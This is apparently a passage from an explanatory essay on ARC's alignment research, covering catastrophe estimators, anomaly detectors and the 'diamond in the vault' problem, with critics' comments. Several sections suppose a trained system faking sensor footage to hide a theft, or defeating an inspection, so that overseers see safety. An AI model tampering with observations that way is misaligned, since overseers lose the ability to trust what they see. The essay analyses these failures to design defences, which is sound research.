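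Dmitry Vaintrob made a broader objection in the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. He liked the work on independence but saw no strong evidence that it could support such an ambitious plan. He compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of basing all of physics on cellular automata, and wanted ARC to develop its mathematics alongside experiments on real systems. Hilton replied that he was comfortable defending the search for mathematical explanations in general, but that ARC had probably focused too much on one specific version. The matching sampling principle partly addresses Vaintrob's objection, since researchers can now test an estimator by comparing it with sampling. The tests on random networks went well, but he doubted whether the idea extends to trained networks.

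Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives it less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

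#### Inputs from the real world

The random networks had inputs from a distribution that a formula describes exactly, but nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning this distribution from samples, even though it forbids generalising from samples of the model's behaviour. It argues that training may have optimised the model to look good to people, while nothing has optimised the questions a chatbot receives to fool people, unless someone has tampered with the data. ARC has spent little time on this so far.

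### What the detector counts as a catastrophe

Even a perfect estimator can only estimate what $C$ measures. The rules of chess determine who has won, but a detector that relies on the vault's footage will output 0 if the footage is faked well enough to hide a theft from a person. Suppose a thief takes the diamond in full view once in a billion runs of one vault, and behind perfectly faked footage once in a hundred runs of another. An exact estimator gives the first vault a catastrophe rate of $10^{-9}$ and the second a rate of zero, so training would favour the second. The problem of reporting what happened to the diamond therefore remains, but it is now part of defining catastrophe.

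ARC's proposed repair is the anomaly detector. Let $A(x)$ be 1 if the output looks safe for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. ARC would then train the model to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M_\theta(x)),\,A(x)\}\big].$$

| What happens | $C$ | $A$ | Counted as a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | 0 | 0 | No |
| A thief takes it in full view | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | 0 | 1 | Yes |
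| The vault stops a thief by a new and honest method | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The last row is a mistake. In a comment on the 2022 post, Vaniver pointed out that in typical important cases, people *want* a system to do things for unusual reasons. A detector that flags every new method would discourage the ingenuity that makes the vault useful. It would also miss tampering that was already common in training, because it would then be part of the usual reason for good footage. This loss also requires a definition of $A$, which nobody has.

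Another commenter under *Returning to ARC* argued that the difficulty is deeper, because no analysis of a model's weights can settle whether an action serves someone's intentions. The answer depends on what they meant, what they would have accepted and who else is affected. *A Mike's-Eye View* largely accepts that something outside the model must settle this. It lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient and calls it the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The objection is weaker for the vault than for alignment in general, because ELK concerns only clear-cut facts, such as whether the diamond is gone.

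For such facts, Christiano suggests a definition that may avoid much of the reporting problem. The estimator would estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. In the vault, $C$ would be 1 if opening the door and testing the stone would reveal a theft. Nobody would have to carry out the inspection each time, or know anything about transistors, as long as the estimator could predict what the inspection would find. Because a system might defeat an ordinary inspection, Christiano imagines asking about a huge investigation with every AI system shut down. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, though he calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

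In 2022, ARC objected to the idea of exposing tampering with a few further actions, because the most thorough tampering might survive an inspection. The same objection applies here. A more extensive imagined investigation would miss less tampering, but a theft that no investigation could uncover would still count as safe. To count such a theft as a catastrophe, the definition would have to refer to what causes people's observations as well as to the observations themselves. ARC has an informal account of how explanations might make that possible, but Christiano says ARC hasn't spent much time on the details recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be harder.
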